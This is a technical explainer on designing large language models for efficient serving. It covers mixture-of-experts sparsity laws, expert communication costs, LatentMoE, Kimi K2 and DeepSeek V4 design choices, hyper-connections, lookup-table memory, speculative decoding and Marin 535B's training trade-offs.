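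In the encoder-decoder design, looping the encoder lowers the loss more than looping the decoder, but it also adds far more computation to prefill. In the 150-million-parameter models, eight rounds in the encoder cut the loss by 0.025 bits per byte, while eight rounds in the decoder cut it by only 0.007. At full size, either loop makes decoding take about four times as much computation. The encoder loop also multiplied prefill computation by five, because every input token must pass through the encoder, while the decoder loop should add almost none. Running the prompt through four rounds and the output through eight kept over 99% of the improvement, and prefill with four rounds took 2.7 times as much computation as without a loop.

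## Mixture-of-experts layers sized for serving

A compressed cache reduces how much data a server reads about earlier tokens, but every new token must still pass through the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's weights. Mixture-of-experts (MoE) layers reduce this computation by using only a few experts per token. Unlike a smaller cache, they help pretraining as much as serving, because the FLOPs for both depend on active parameters.

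*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro et al., 2025) fitted a formula to more than 280 training runs and used it to find the best model for a given training budget. With 10²² training FLOPs, the best dense model has 18.8 billion parameters and trains on 88.6 billion tokens. The best model with 32 experts per layer, of which each token uses one, has 12.2 billion active parameters and trains on 136.9 billion tokens. It reaches a lower loss than the dense model and needs 35% fewer FLOPs per token served.

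The 32-expert model needs much more memory than the dense one. If experts account for two thirds of the active parameters, it has about 264 billion parameters in total, 14 times as many as the dense model, and a server must keep all of them in memory. If the server spreads the experts over several chips, it must also send tokens between the chips at every layer.

### Sparsity without a memory limit

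An MoE model's sparsity is the share of its experts, or in some papers of its parameters, that a token leaves idle. At Apple, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, added two sparsity terms to the Chinchilla law:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ × N^γ) + e

Let N be the total number of parameters, S the fraction that are inactive for a given token, and D the number of training tokens. Training FLOPs depend only on the active parameters, so the training budget is roughly C = 6 × (1 − S) × N × D. At every training budget tested, the loss fell as sparsity rose, provided that the total parameter count could grow too. As sparsity rose, the lowest loss came from models with more total parameters but fewer active ones. The extra experts give the model more capacity, and the smaller active count leaves FLOPs for more training tokens.

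*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues at Ant Group, 2025) isolated the effect of the number of experts by increasing it from 2 to 256 while keeping the FLOPs per token constant. At every training budget from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, the loss continued to fall through the sparsest setting, in which 0.8% of the experts were active. The advantage over dense models grew with the budget.

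From these runs, the team predicted that at 10²² FLOPs a well-designed MoE model would need less than a seventh of the compute of an equally good dense model. To test this, it trained Ling-mini-beta, which has 0.85 billion active parameters out of 17.5 billion, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The MoE model finished with a lower loss after about a seventh of the computation, but it takes up 2.9 times as much memory.

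### How memory and machine time limit sparsity

When Abnar and colleagues fixed the total number of parameters, as a server's memory would, increasing sparsity lowered the loss only up to a point and then raised it, because each increase left fewer active parameters. The best sparsity is higher for larger models and lower for larger training budgets.

Ludziejewski and colleagues calculated the best number of experts (one means a dense model) for three common amounts of memory. The memory has to hold the weights, at two bytes each, and a KV cache for 16,000 tokens.

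| Training FLOPs | 24 GB (one RTX 4090) | 80 GB (one H100) | 640 GB (eight H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ | 1 | 1 | 16 |

A lab with a large training budget and a small target machine should therefore train a dense model, which uses every stored parameter for every token. The bottom rows extrapolate far beyond the experiments, in which the largest model had 5 billion parameters.

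MoE can still outperform dense models under a tight memory limit. In one experiment, a dense model and two MoE models, each with 1.1 billion total parameters, were trained with the same number of FLOPs. The MoE models with two and four experts needed 36% and 61% fewer FLOPs per token than the dense model, so they could train on more text, and both reached a lower loss. The dense model had trained well past its own optimal token count, which is when MoE should have an advantage.

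Machine time limits how sparse a model should be, even for a lab that cares only about loss. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) fitted a similar law to about 150 runs at Amazon. With a fixed FLOP budget, the best model was again the sparsest one the law covered, which stores 67 parameters for each active one. But sparser models spend more time sending tokens between chips and running small, inefficient matrix multiplications. On 512 NVIDIA B200 chips, the sparsest design in one comparison took 1.7 times as long per useful FLOP as the densest.

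The researchers then fixed the number of chips and training days instead of the FLOPs. Across clusters of 128 to 1,024 chips and runs of 10 to 40 days, the best designs had 12 to 27 total parameters for each active one. This range depends on their software. In their main example, the best design used only about 12% of the chips' peak speed, and faster communication between chips would probably favor sparser models.

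The ratio of total to active parameters also depends on how a model divides its active parameters between expert layers and everything else. Wan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, trained more than 670 models, all with 288 experts and 8 active ones, so the ratio rose only when expert layers held a larger share of the active parameters. The loss was nearly flat between 18 and 25 total parameters per active one. A lab could therefore choose 18 over 25 and store 28% fewer parameters with almost no increase in loss. Tian and colleagues raised the ratio differently, by adding experts and leaving the rest of the model unchanged, so the two results do not conflict.

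Recent large models fall within or somewhat above these ranges. The figures for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and K3 come from *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025), a Chinese explainer that reproduces part of Moonshot's report, and from LMSYS.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Total per active |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 22 |
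| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 |

### Reading the experts' weights

None of these laws includes the time a server spends on the experts. NVIDIA's *LatentMoE* (Elango, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time for Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open model from Alibaba. Each layer has 128 experts and sends each token to 8 of them. A token's vector has *d* = 4,096 numbers, which each expert maps to *m* = 1,536 in its hidden layer. The estimate assumes 64 GB200 chips, each holding two experts from every layer.

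A GB200 can do 10 quadrillion four-bit operations per second and read 8 trillion bytes per second from memory. It is therefore compute-bound only above 1,250 FLOPs per byte. For an expert that receives *t* tokens at once, Elango and colleagues put the arithmetic intensity at

2 × *t* × *d* × *m* / (*d* × *m* + *t* × (*d* + *m*))

The numerator is the arithmetic, and the denominator is the memory traffic for the expert's weights and the tokens' vectors. The ratio reaches 1,250 when *t* is about 1,418. Each expert receives one sixteenth of the batch, so the server would need about 22,700 simultaneous requests during decode to reach that ratio. A service that has to answer quickly runs much smaller batches, with perhaps a few hundred tokens per expert, so its chips spend most of their time loading weights.

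This threshold is probably too high, because the formula counts one byte for every number and a four-bit number takes up half a byte. Halving the memory traffic lowers the threshold to about 434 tokens per expert. Small batches still leave the chips waiting for memory, but a service with a few hundred tokens per expert would be close to the break-even point.

### Sending tokens between chips

With large batches, the time spent on communication matters more. A token usually needs experts that sit on other chips, so its own chip sends out the token's vector and gets a result of the same length back from each expert. NVIDIA's estimate allows half a byte per number on the way out and two bytes on the way back, or 2.5 × *d* bytes for each pair of token and expert. The expert does 2 × *d* × *m* FLOPs for the pair. With *F* for the chip's peak speed and *B* for the bandwidth of its links to other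 chips, which is 900 billion bytes per second in each direction,

communication time / computation time = (2.5 × *d* / *B*) / (2 × *d* × *m* / *F*) = 1.25 × *F* / (*m* × *B*) ≈ 9

By this estimate, the chips would spend nine times as long exchanging tokens as computing on them.

DeepSeek reached a much more favourable result for V4-Pro. A chip can exchange the tokens for some experts while it computes on others, so communication adds no time as long as it takes no longer than the computation. DeepSeek counts 6 FLOPs for each combination of a number in the token's vector and a number in the expert's width, and 3 bytes for each number in the vector. Communication can therefore disappear behind computation when

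*C* / *B* ≤ 2 × expert width = 2 × 3,072 = 6,144 FLOPs per byte

where *C* is the chip's computing speed. In NVIDIA's example the corresponding limit is only 1,229, and the chip's ratio is 11,111.

Four assumptions account for the whole difference. The table changes them one at a time, starting from NVIDIA's figures for the GB200.

| Assumption | Communication time / computation time |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA's estimate | 9.0 |
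| Three matrices per expert instead of one | 3.0 |
| Eight-bit arithmetic, at half the four-bit speed | 1.5 |
| 3 bytes per number sent and returned, instead of 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Experts 3,072 numbers wide instead of 1,536 | 0.9 |

DeepSeek is right that an expert of this kind has three matrices: one to expand the vector, one to compute a gate that scales the expanded numbers, and one to shrink the result. Elango and colleagues list all three in describing their own design, but their communication estimate includes the arithmetic for only one. Their smallest test model has 27 layers with 64 experts each. With three 2,048 × 1,408 matrices per expert, the experts have 14.9 billion parameters in total, nearly all of the model's 16 billion, which confirms the count.

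Eight-bit speed is also the fairer assumption for V4. Its four-bit expert weights multiply eight-bit vectors, and DeepSeek notes that current chips run this combination no faster than ordinary eight-bit arithmetic.

Expert width is the only item in the table that is part of the model's basic shape. Doubling an expert's width doubles the arithmetic it does on each vector, which gives the chip more time to send the next vector. With Qwen3's narrow experts, communication would still take 1.8 times as long as computation.

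Tian and colleagues varied expert size while holding total parameters and FLOPs constant, and found the lowest loss with narrow experts, between a sixth and a quarter as wide as the model. In a model with a width of 7,168, such as V3, those experts would be about 1,200 to 1,800 wide. On a GB200 with eight-bit arithmetic, experts this narrow would make communication take 1.6 to 2.3 times as long as computation. When Sarkar and colleagues accounted for machine time in training, their best experts were usually about 0.6 times as wide as the model.

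### Experts in a smaller space

LatentMoE, the design that Elango and colleagues propose, shortens the vectors instead of widening the experts. One matrix, shared by all the experts in a layer, compresses each token's vector *x* from *d* numbers to a smaller number ℓ. The chips send the compressed vector to the selected experts, which work entirely in the smaller space. The layer adds up their results and expands the sum back to *d* numbers with another shared matrix:

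output = *W*_up · Σ *p*_i × Expert_i(*W*_down · *x*) + shared experts(*x*)

Here *p*_i is the weight that the router gives to expert *i*. The router and the shared experts, which process every token, still take the full vector as input.

The researchers also considered using fewer or narrower experts per token. Either change would save time, but it would reduce the number of non-linear units per token, which they expected to harm quality. Shortening the vector leaves that number unchanged. If the vector is a quarter as long, each expert has a quarter of the weights, so a model of the same total size can hold four times as many experts.

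The savings can improve either speed or quality. The efficient version sends each token to as many experts as before, so it sends a quarter as much data and reads a quarter as many expert weights. The accurate version sends each token to four times as many experts, which returns both amounts to their original level. These settings are for the model with 95 billion parameters, and the test scores are from after 300 billion training tokens.

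| | Standard MoE | Efficient LatentMoE | Accurate LatentMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the vector sent | 4,096 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Experts per layer | 128 | 512 | 512 |
| Experts per token | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Active parameters | 8.47 billion | 5.62 billion | 8.44 billion |
| Total parameters | 94.4 billion | 94.8 billion | 94.8 billion |
| Validation loss | Baseline | About the same | Lower |
| MMLU-Pro | 29.3 | 34.8 | 34.9 |
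| Maths tests | 64.4 | 63.6 | 64.9 |

Elango and colleagues plot the losses without giving numbers, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. The pattern was the same in a 16-billion-parameter model. At that size, the loss also held steady at compression ratios up to four. Compressing by four without adding experts raised the loss considerably, but it also removed about three quarters of the expert weights, so the result is weak evidence about compression itself.

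The efficient version of LatentMoE is the most relevant to the conflict between loss and serving efficiency. It matched the standard model's loss with a third fewer active parameters, so it needs less compute per token in both training and serving. It also led by more than five points on MMLU-Pro, which is odd for a model with the same loss. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a three-point lead appeared in a different architecture with 73 billion parameters after a trillion training tokens. All the models used training settings tuned for the standard design, which should put LatentMoE at a disadvantage if anything.

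There is less evidence on speed. On two H100 chips, the accurate version of the 73-billion-parameter model generated 12% fewer tokens per second than the standard design for a single request, and between 6% fewer and 4% more with 4 to 128 requests at once. Two chips exchange far fewer tokens than 64 chips do, so this test barely measures the communication problem.

NVIDIA's only evidence at a trillion parameters is a simulation. It suggests that a standard version of Kimi K2 would need 1.35 trillion parameters to match a 1-trillion-parameter LatentMoE version, and would be 1.24 to 3.46 times slower. The 1.35 trillion figure comes from a curve fitted to the MMLU scores of six dense Qwen models, which is a weak basis for predictions about an MoE model of this size.

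LatentMoE reduces communication and computation in proportion to the length of the vector, so the ratio between them does not change. If a model's experts are too narrow for computation to hide communication, they remain too narrow, although the server finishes both tasks sooner.

NVIDIA has used the design in its Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra models. Moonshot then adopted it for Kimi K3 in essentially the same form as in Nemotron 3 Ultra, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. K3 has 896 experts per layer and sends each token to 16 of them, according to model notes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks inference performance.

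### Kimi K2 on DeepSeek-V3's budget

Moonshot released Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model, in July 2025. Shaowei Liu, an engineer who worked on its serving software, explained its main design choices in a post on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. Before training K2, Moonshot ran many scaling experiments on alternative architectures, and none beat DeepSeek-V3's. The team therefore kept V3's structure and changed only its dimensions. It considered V3's cost the most it could afford, so K2 had to reach a clearly lower loss without costing more to train or serve.

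Moonshot made four changes.

| Change from V3 | Effect on decode | Effect on prefill | Effect on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 experts per layer instead of 256 | About 2.5 GB more weights for each chip to read per pass | None | Lower, the main gain |
| 64 attention heads instead of 128 | About 5 GB less to read | Less attention work, especially on long inputs | Slightly higher |
| 1 dense layer at the start instead of 3 | A few hundred megabytes more | None | No figure |
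| No groups of experts | Needs copies of busy experts | Needs copies of busy experts | Lower expected, no figure |

Moonshot's pretraining team found that adding experts lowered the loss even when the number of active parameters stayed the same. The K2 report tests this by varying the total number of experts while keeping 8 active and 1 shared in every model, according to a caption reproduced in Guo's (2025) review of the model. The extra experts add no time to prefill, because long inputs give every expert enough tokens to keep the chips computing.

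Decode runs with smaller batches, and memory bandwidth limits its speed. Liu compares V3 and K2 on 128 chips, with one byte per weight. For V3, each chip holds two routed experts and a copy of the shared expert per layer, or about 7.5 gigabytes over all layers. For K2, each chip holds three routed experts and the shared one, or about 10 gigabytes.

K2 offsets the weights of its extra experts by halving the number of attention heads. Every chip keeps its own copy of the attention weights, so this cut reduces the load on each chip by the full amount, while the experts' extra weights are spread over all 128. The heads' matrices shrank from about 10 billion parameters to 5 billion. Each chip reads about 15 gigabytes of weights per pass for K2 and 17.5 for V3, even though K2 has 1.5 times as many parameters. The KV cache stays the same size because all heads share MLA's cached vector. In Moonshot's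 tests, the quality lost from fewer heads was far smaller than the quality gained from more experts.

The bottom layers are dense because the router distributes tokens badly there, which wastes experts. Moonshot saw the problem only in the first layer, so it replaced the other two dense layers with MoE layers.

V3's router first picks groups of experts and then chooses experts within them. Grouping helps even out the load when a chip holds several experts from the same group. K2 runs on so many chips that each holds very few experts, so Moonshot dropped the groups and let the router combine any experts. The server instead has to even out the load by keeping extra copies of the busiest experts. *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (LMSYS, 2025) describes serving K2 on 128 H200 chips, with decode machines that held 96 such copies in addition to the model's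 own 384 experts. In V4, DeepSeek later removed a similar restriction, a limit on how many machines a token's experts could be on.

Liu's estimates assume that communication overlaps perfectly with computation, and they apply to the chip that Moonshot uses. Liu warns against copying the design blindly, because the batch size at which a chip runs out of bandwidth differs between chip models. The post gives no loss figures, so outsiders cannot check how much quality K2 gained from its roughly 370 billion extra parameters or gave up by halving its attention heads.

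### Four-bit experts and overlapping communication

V4 stores its routed experts' weights in four bits each, which reduces the memory they need. V4-Pro's experts hold nearly all of its 1.6 trillion parameters, so its weights take up roughly 0.8 terabytes, compared with 1.6 at eight bits. Each chip also reads half as many bytes per pass.

Storing each weight in fewer bytes reduces the batch a server needs. An expert with three matrices does two FLOPs per token for every weight it loads. With one byte per weight, a GB200 running eight-bit arithmetic reaches its break-even point of 625 FLOPs per byte at about 313 tokens per expert. With half a byte, about 156 tokens are enough. Counting the traffic for the tokens' own vectors raises both numbers somewhat.

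The arithmetic itself gets no faster on today's chips. DeepSeek estimates that future hardware could run four-bit by eight-bit multiplication a third more efficiently.

DeepSeek prepared the experts for four-bit storage with quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding during training so that the weights can adapt to it. It did this in post-training, so the rounding did not affect the base model's pretraining loss. Moonshot follows a similar schedule for Kimi K3. According to LMSYS, it starts simulating four-bit expert weights during supervised fine-tuning and keeps the attention layers, the routers, the shared experts and LatentMoE's compression matrices in higher precision. Every token uses these parts, and together they make up less than 3.7% of the model's weights, so storing them in higher precision takes little memory.

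DeepSeek also had to write software that overlaps communication with computation. An MoE layer has four steps: the chips send out the tokens, the experts expand them, the experts shrink them again, and the chips return the results. Ordinary software finishes each step before it starts the next. DeepSeek fused the steps into one program, MegaMoE, which divides the experts into small waves. While a chip computes on one wave, it receives the tokens for the next and returns the results of the one before.

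DeepSeek tested the scheme on NVIDIA and Huawei Ascend chips. The scheme ran general inference workloads 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong software that does not fuse the steps. It was up to 1.96 times as fast on workloads that need quick answers from small batches, such as reinforcement-learning rollouts and fast agents.

Overlapping two tasks can at most double the speed, and only when both take equally long. If the older software overlapped nothing, a speedup of 1.5 to 1.73 means communication took 50% to 73% as long as computation. The ratio of 0.9 calculated for V4-Pro's experts on a GB200 would allow a speedup of 1.9.

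The fused program changes no weights, so it does not affect loss. It also limits how much faster links between chips help. DeepSeek argues that once a chip has one gigabyte per second of link bandwidth for every 6.1 trillion FLOPs per second, more bandwidth brings little benefit for a model with V4-Pro's experts, and that chip designers should use the silicon for something else.

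## Parts added to lower the loss, and how serving changes them

Compressed caches, short attention windows and four-bit weights make a model cheaper to run but can reduce its quality. DeepSeek's recent models also contain parts meant to lower the loss. These parts add few FLOPs, but they put loads on a server that a FLOP count doesn't include, such as extra memory traffic. V4.1-Flash has two of them, and DeepSeek changed both to make them easier to serve.

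### Several residual streams

In an ordinary transformer, every attention or feed-forward step adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream:

*x*_(l+1) = *x*_l + F_l(*x*_l)

Here F_l is the step and *x*_l is the stream before it. The addition lets information from early layers reach later ones unchanged. Hyper-connections keep *n* streams for each token. If the rows of *X*_l are the streams, the update becomes

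*X*_(l+1) = *B*_l · *X*_l + *C*_l · F_l(*A*_l · *X*_l)

*A* holds *n* weights that blend the streams into one input for the step. *C* holds *n* weights that distribute the output over the streams, and the *n* × *n* matrix *B* mixes the streams with each other. The model computes all three from the token's own streams. The step still works on a single vector of the usual length, so the amount of arithmetic hardly increases.

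In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) tested the three parts in turn. Learning *B* alone lowered the loss by 0.022, and learning all three lowered it by 0.027. But *B* also made large models unstable. The matrices of successive steps multiply, so if each enlarged the signal by 10%, it would grow about 300-fold after 60 steps. In a model with 27 billion parameters, the team measured nearly 3,000-fold amplification, and the loss jumped at around training step 12,000.

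The remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), forces *B* to be doubly stochastic, meaning it has no negative entries and every row and column adds up to 1. Suppose two streams hold the values 6 and 2, and *B* replaces each value with three quarters of itself plus one quarter of the other. The new values are 5 and 3, and the total is still 8. The product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so the total stays the same through any number of layers. The model computes *B* by making all entries positive and then alternately rescaling the columns and rows, 20 times. The result is only approximately doubly stochastic, and the measured amplification reached about 1.6.

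With four streams, the 27-billion-parameter model finished with a loss 0.021 lower than the same model with ordinary residual connections. Its MMLU score rose from 59.0 to 63.4, and its score on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, rose from 43.8 to 51.0. Training took 6.7% longer. For a lab that cares about loss, the extra time is worth it, because by the refitted Chinchilla formula, 6.7% more training tokens would lower the loss of a model trained on 260 billion tokens by only about 0.003.

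DeepSeek adopted mHC in V4, where it increased memory traffic because the server has to read and write four streams instead of one. V4's software ran one program to update the streams, then one to compute the coefficients, then one to mix the input for the next step. Together, the three programs moved 20 × *d* numbers per token and step, where *d* is the length of one stream.

Fusing the programs helps only up to a point. The weights in *A* depend on all *d* positions of the streams, so the chip must read the streams to the end before it knows *A*, and then read them again to apply it. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* removes the second reading with a small change to the model, Single-Pass mHC:

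*X*_(l+1) = *B*_l · *X*_l + *C*_l · F_l(*A*_(l−1) · *X*_l)

Each step now uses the mixing weights computed in the previous step. The chip can process the streams in pieces, applying the old weights to each piece while it gathers what it needs to compute the new weights.

| Version | Numbers moved per token and step | With four streams |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate programs (V4) | (4*n* + 4) × *d* | 20 × *d* |
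| One fused program, original equation | (3*n* + 2) × *d* | 14 × *d* |
| One fused program, shifted weights | (2*n* + 2) × *d* | 10 × *d* |

A rough estimate shows why DeepSeek made the change. On a GB200 at peak eight-bit speed, the arithmetic of one V4.1-Flash expert layer takes about 0.1 microseconds per token. Moving 20 × 5,120 two-byte numbers takes about 0.026 microseconds, a quarter as long, and the shift halves that time. The change did not help pretraining, where DeepSeek kept the separate programs. DeepSeek calls the loss in quality negligible but gives no figure.

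### A lookup table for phrases

Transformers use several layers to work out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" refers to one person. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, propose storing such knowledge in a table-lookup module called Engram. For each token, the module takes the last two and the last three tokens (n-grams), ignoring differences such as capital letters. A fixed formula (a hash) turns each n-gram into a row number, and the module fetches that row. Eight hashes, each with its own table, do this in parallel, so two phrases that share a row in one table rarely share rows in all of them.

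The fetched vector *e* knows nothing about the rest of the text. The module therefore compares it with the token's current vector *h* and scales it by the result:

gate = sigmoid(norm(*h*) · norm(*W*_K · *e*) / √*d*)

output = gate × (*W*_V · *e*)

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so a phrase that doesn't fit the context contributes almost nothing. The original design then uses a short convolution, a weighted sum over four positions, to combine the outputs of nearby tokens, and adds the result to the residual stream.

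Each token reads the same small number of rows, however large the tables are. Like inactive experts, the tables add parameters without adding FLOPs, so the team tested ways to divide a fixed number of inactive parameters between experts and tables. In models with about 10 billion parameters, the loss was 1.7248 with experts alone and 1.7109 with about a fifth of the inactive parameters moved into tables. Moving much more than that raised the loss again. A larger comparison trained every model on the same 262 billion tokens with 3.8 billion active parameters.

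| | Experts only | Experts and table | Larger table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 26.7 billion | 26.7 billion | 39.5 billion |
| Table parameters | 0 | 5.7 billion | 18.5 billion |
| Routed experts per layer | 72 | 55 | 55 |
| Validation loss | 1.634 | 1.622 | 1.610 |
| MMLU | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

The first two columns are a matched comparison, in which loss falls by only 0.012 while test scores rise by three to five points. When the team switched off the table in a finished model, the model kept only 29% of its score on the trivia test TriviaQA but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, so the table seems to hold mainly facts.

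Tables are easier to serve than experts. A router chooses experts only once a token reaches the layer, but a table's row numbers depend only on the text, so the server can work them out in advance. It can keep the tables in the host machine's cheaper memory and fetch the rows while the chip computes earlier layers. On an H800, adding a 100-billion-parameter table this way reduced throughput by 1.9% for a 4-billion-parameter dense model and 2.8% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The test did not include an MoE model, where other traffic might compete with the fetches.

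Placing the module at a later layer gives the server more time to fetch the rows, but in a 12-layer test model the loss was lowest with the module at layer 2 and rose as it moved deeper. V4.1-Flash has one module at its second layer and another at its fifteenth. Their tables hold 196 billion parameters, or 196 gigabytes at one byte each. The model reads about 12 kilobytes of this per token.

For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek dropped the convolution because its gains "do not justify the added complexity in our inference stack". Removing it from the 12-layer model had raised the loss only marginally. DeepSeek doesn't specify the complexity in the report, but one likely source is that a convolution needs the outputs of earlier tokens, so the server would have to keep them for every request and restore them whenever it resumed a stored conversation.

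### A four-bit format that most chips support

DeepSeek made a similar choice for the indexer, the component that scores cache entries for sparse attention. The indexer's queries and keys are four-bit numbers in the MXFP4 format. Other formats were more accurate in DeepSeek's experiments, but it chose MXFP4 because it is an open industry standard and runs on the widest range of hardware. The indexer multiplies its four-bit numbers directly, so a chip without built-in support for the format would lose the speed advantage. The main cache needs no such support, so DeepSeek could use a more accurate four-bit format for it.

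### Drafting tokens ahead

Speculative decoding speeds up decode without changing the model's output. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them in one pass, much as it would process a short prompt. It accepts each drafted token with probability

min(1, *p*_main / *p*_draft)

where the two *p*'s are the probabilities that the main model and the draft model give to the token. The first rejection discards everything after it, and the main model supplies the next token itself. This rule reproduces the main model's probabilities exactly. If the main model accepts each of five drafted tokens 80% of the time, a pass yields 3.7 tokens on average instead of one, though the fifth draft survives only a third of the time.

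A draft module can lower pretraining loss as well as speed up inference. In V3 and V4, DeepSeek trained one with the rest of the model throughout pretraining. This method, multi-token prediction, makes the model predict the token after next as well as the next one. According to DeepSeek's V3 report, its chief purpose was to improve the main model, because the extra task gives the shared layers more to learn from. Faster decoding was a second benefit, since the trained module could also draft tokens.

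In V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek left multi-token prediction out of pretraining. It trained a new module, DSpark, afterwards, with the main model frozen. The two train together during post-training, but DSpark's errors don't affect the main model's weights. DSpark therefore can't affect the pretraining loss, and its only purpose is to speed up serving and reinforcement-learning rollouts. DeepSeek's account of the change doesn't compare main models trained with and without multi-token prediction, so the effect of dropping it is unknown.

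*DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) aims to produce long drafts quickly. Drafting one token at a time takes longer as the draft grows, but tokens drafted all at once can't be chosen to fit each other, so when "of course" and "no problem" are both likely, the result may be "of problem". DSpark drafts five tokens at once, then corrects them from left to right using a table of which tokens tend to follow which. A full table for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would need 16 billion entries, so DSpark approximates it with two matrices that hold about 66 million entries in total.

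DSpark also estimates how likely each drafted token is to be accepted, and the server uses the estimates to decide how many to check. On live traffic, V4-Flash users got answers 60% to 85% faster than with multi-token prediction, at the same total throughput, and V4-Pro users got them 57% to 78% faster.

### Why drafted tokens are no longer free

On a dense model, checking a few extra tokens takes almost no extra time when memory bandwidth limits speed, because the processors have spare capacity. *The economics of speculative decoding* (Finn, 2026) explains how two of the features that make current models cheap to serve have changed this.

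Sparse experts are one part added to lower the loss. V4-Flash sends each token to 6 of 256 experts, and a drafted token usually needs different experts from its neighbours, so the chip has to load more weights. If the router picks experts evenly and independently, a pass over *t* tokens loads on average 256 × (1 − (1 − 6/256)^*t*) experts per layer.

| Requests in the batch | Experts loaded without drafts | With five drafts per request | Increase |
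|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 34 | 5.7 times |
| 10 | 54 | 194 | 3.6 times |
| 100 | 232 | 256 | 1.1 times |

Real tokens from the same text probably share more experts than this. Still, Saxena, Tsai and colleagues (2025) found in *Utility-Driven Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts* that checking drafts made passes two to three times as long, and that drafting could slow a model down by up to 1.5 times. *MoE-Spec* (McDanel, Li and colleagues, 2026) caps the number of experts a checking pass may load, which probably means skipping some that the router chose.

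As the last row of the table shows, drafts add little loading once the batch is large enough to need nearly every expert. An MoE model also needs a far larger batch than a dense one before arithmetic becomes the limit. Finn estimates that V4-Flash's expert layers approach that limit about 37 times more slowly. This fits the finding in *MoESD* that MoE models gain more from speculative decoding than dense models do at medium batch sizes.

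Compressed attention also takes away spare capacity. Drafted tokens read the same cache as the token before them, so they add arithmetic without adding cache traffic. NVIDIA puts the arithmetic intensity of attention in decode at about

2 × *G* × (1 + *D*)

where *G* is the number of query heads per key-value head and *D* is the number of drafted tokens. With eight query heads per key-value head, five drafts raise the intensity from 16 to 96, still well below the 295 or so at which an H800 runs out of arithmetic. MLA already needs about 242 FLOPs per byte without any drafts, so even one drafted token takes it past the limit, and the server pays for that token whether or not the main model accepts it. In a follow-up, Finn, in *Adaptive speculative decoding*, concludes that the server should choose the number of drafts at run time.

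DSpark's scheduler checks nearly all the drafts when there are few users. As load rises, it checks only those likely to be accepted, because each rejected token takes up batch space that another user could have used. LMSYS's *DSpark in SGLang* (2026) describes the same problem. With five drafts per request, the main model has to check five tokens for every request, and beyond some load this takes more time than it saves. A speedup measured on a dense model or a quiet server therefore doesn't carry over to a busy MoE model with a compressed cache.

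### Training speed first: Marin 535B

Other projects have different priorities. On 5 November 2026, Marin, an open-development project at Open Athena, finished pretraining a model with 535 billion total and 23 billion active parameters on 18 trillion tokens. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) lists three goals: to train the best possible model by December on 768 GB200 chips that arrived in mid-July, to show that the project could train a large MoE model stably and predictably, and to provide a base for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The schedule allowed about 25 days for preparation, 80 for training and 15 in reserve.

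Dial weighed three things in choosing the architecture: how much the model learns per FLOP, inference speed, and model FLOPs utilisation, the share of the chips' peak speed that training achieves. Utilisation mattered most. Every week the team asked whether another week of tuning would save more time than it took. A week was 7 of the 80 training days, so the tuning had to raise training speed by about a tenth to break even. An earlier Marin model had shown why theoretical savings weren't enough. Its design should have trained 6.7 times as fast as the project's dense recipe, but on Google's TPU v4 chips it was only 3.6 times as fast (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*).

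The final run reached 21.5% utilisation. Marin's training software gave each expert room for a fixed number of tokens and dropped the overflow, which came to 3.4% of all token-to-expert assignments. Marin accepted this small, steady error in training in return for speed and a larger model. According to Wojdyla (2026), *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, sending tokens to the chips that hold their experts made room for 535 billion parameters instead of 360 billion at the same active size.

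Marin's design includes parts that reduce serving cost, including LatentMoE, grouped-query attention and a 2,048-token attention window in three of every four layers. Dial classes these as standard. Marin also uses short convolutions in three places in each layer, and DeepSeek removed a similar part from Engram for serving reasons.

Much of the evidence behind Marin's choices concerns stability. Two earlier MoE runs had finished within 1% of their predicted loss without spikes, and Dial wanted a larger benefit from any design that differed greatly from theirs. In one test, a change to how the optimizer treated the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors, looked harmless at the planned learning rate, where the largest gradient spike was 6 times the median. The largest spike rose to 60 times the median at a 20% higher rate and 700 times at a 40% higher rate, so the team dropped the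 change. Dial reasons that a model still approaching the frontier loses value gradually as its quality falls, so a failed run would be worse for Marin than a slightly weaker model.

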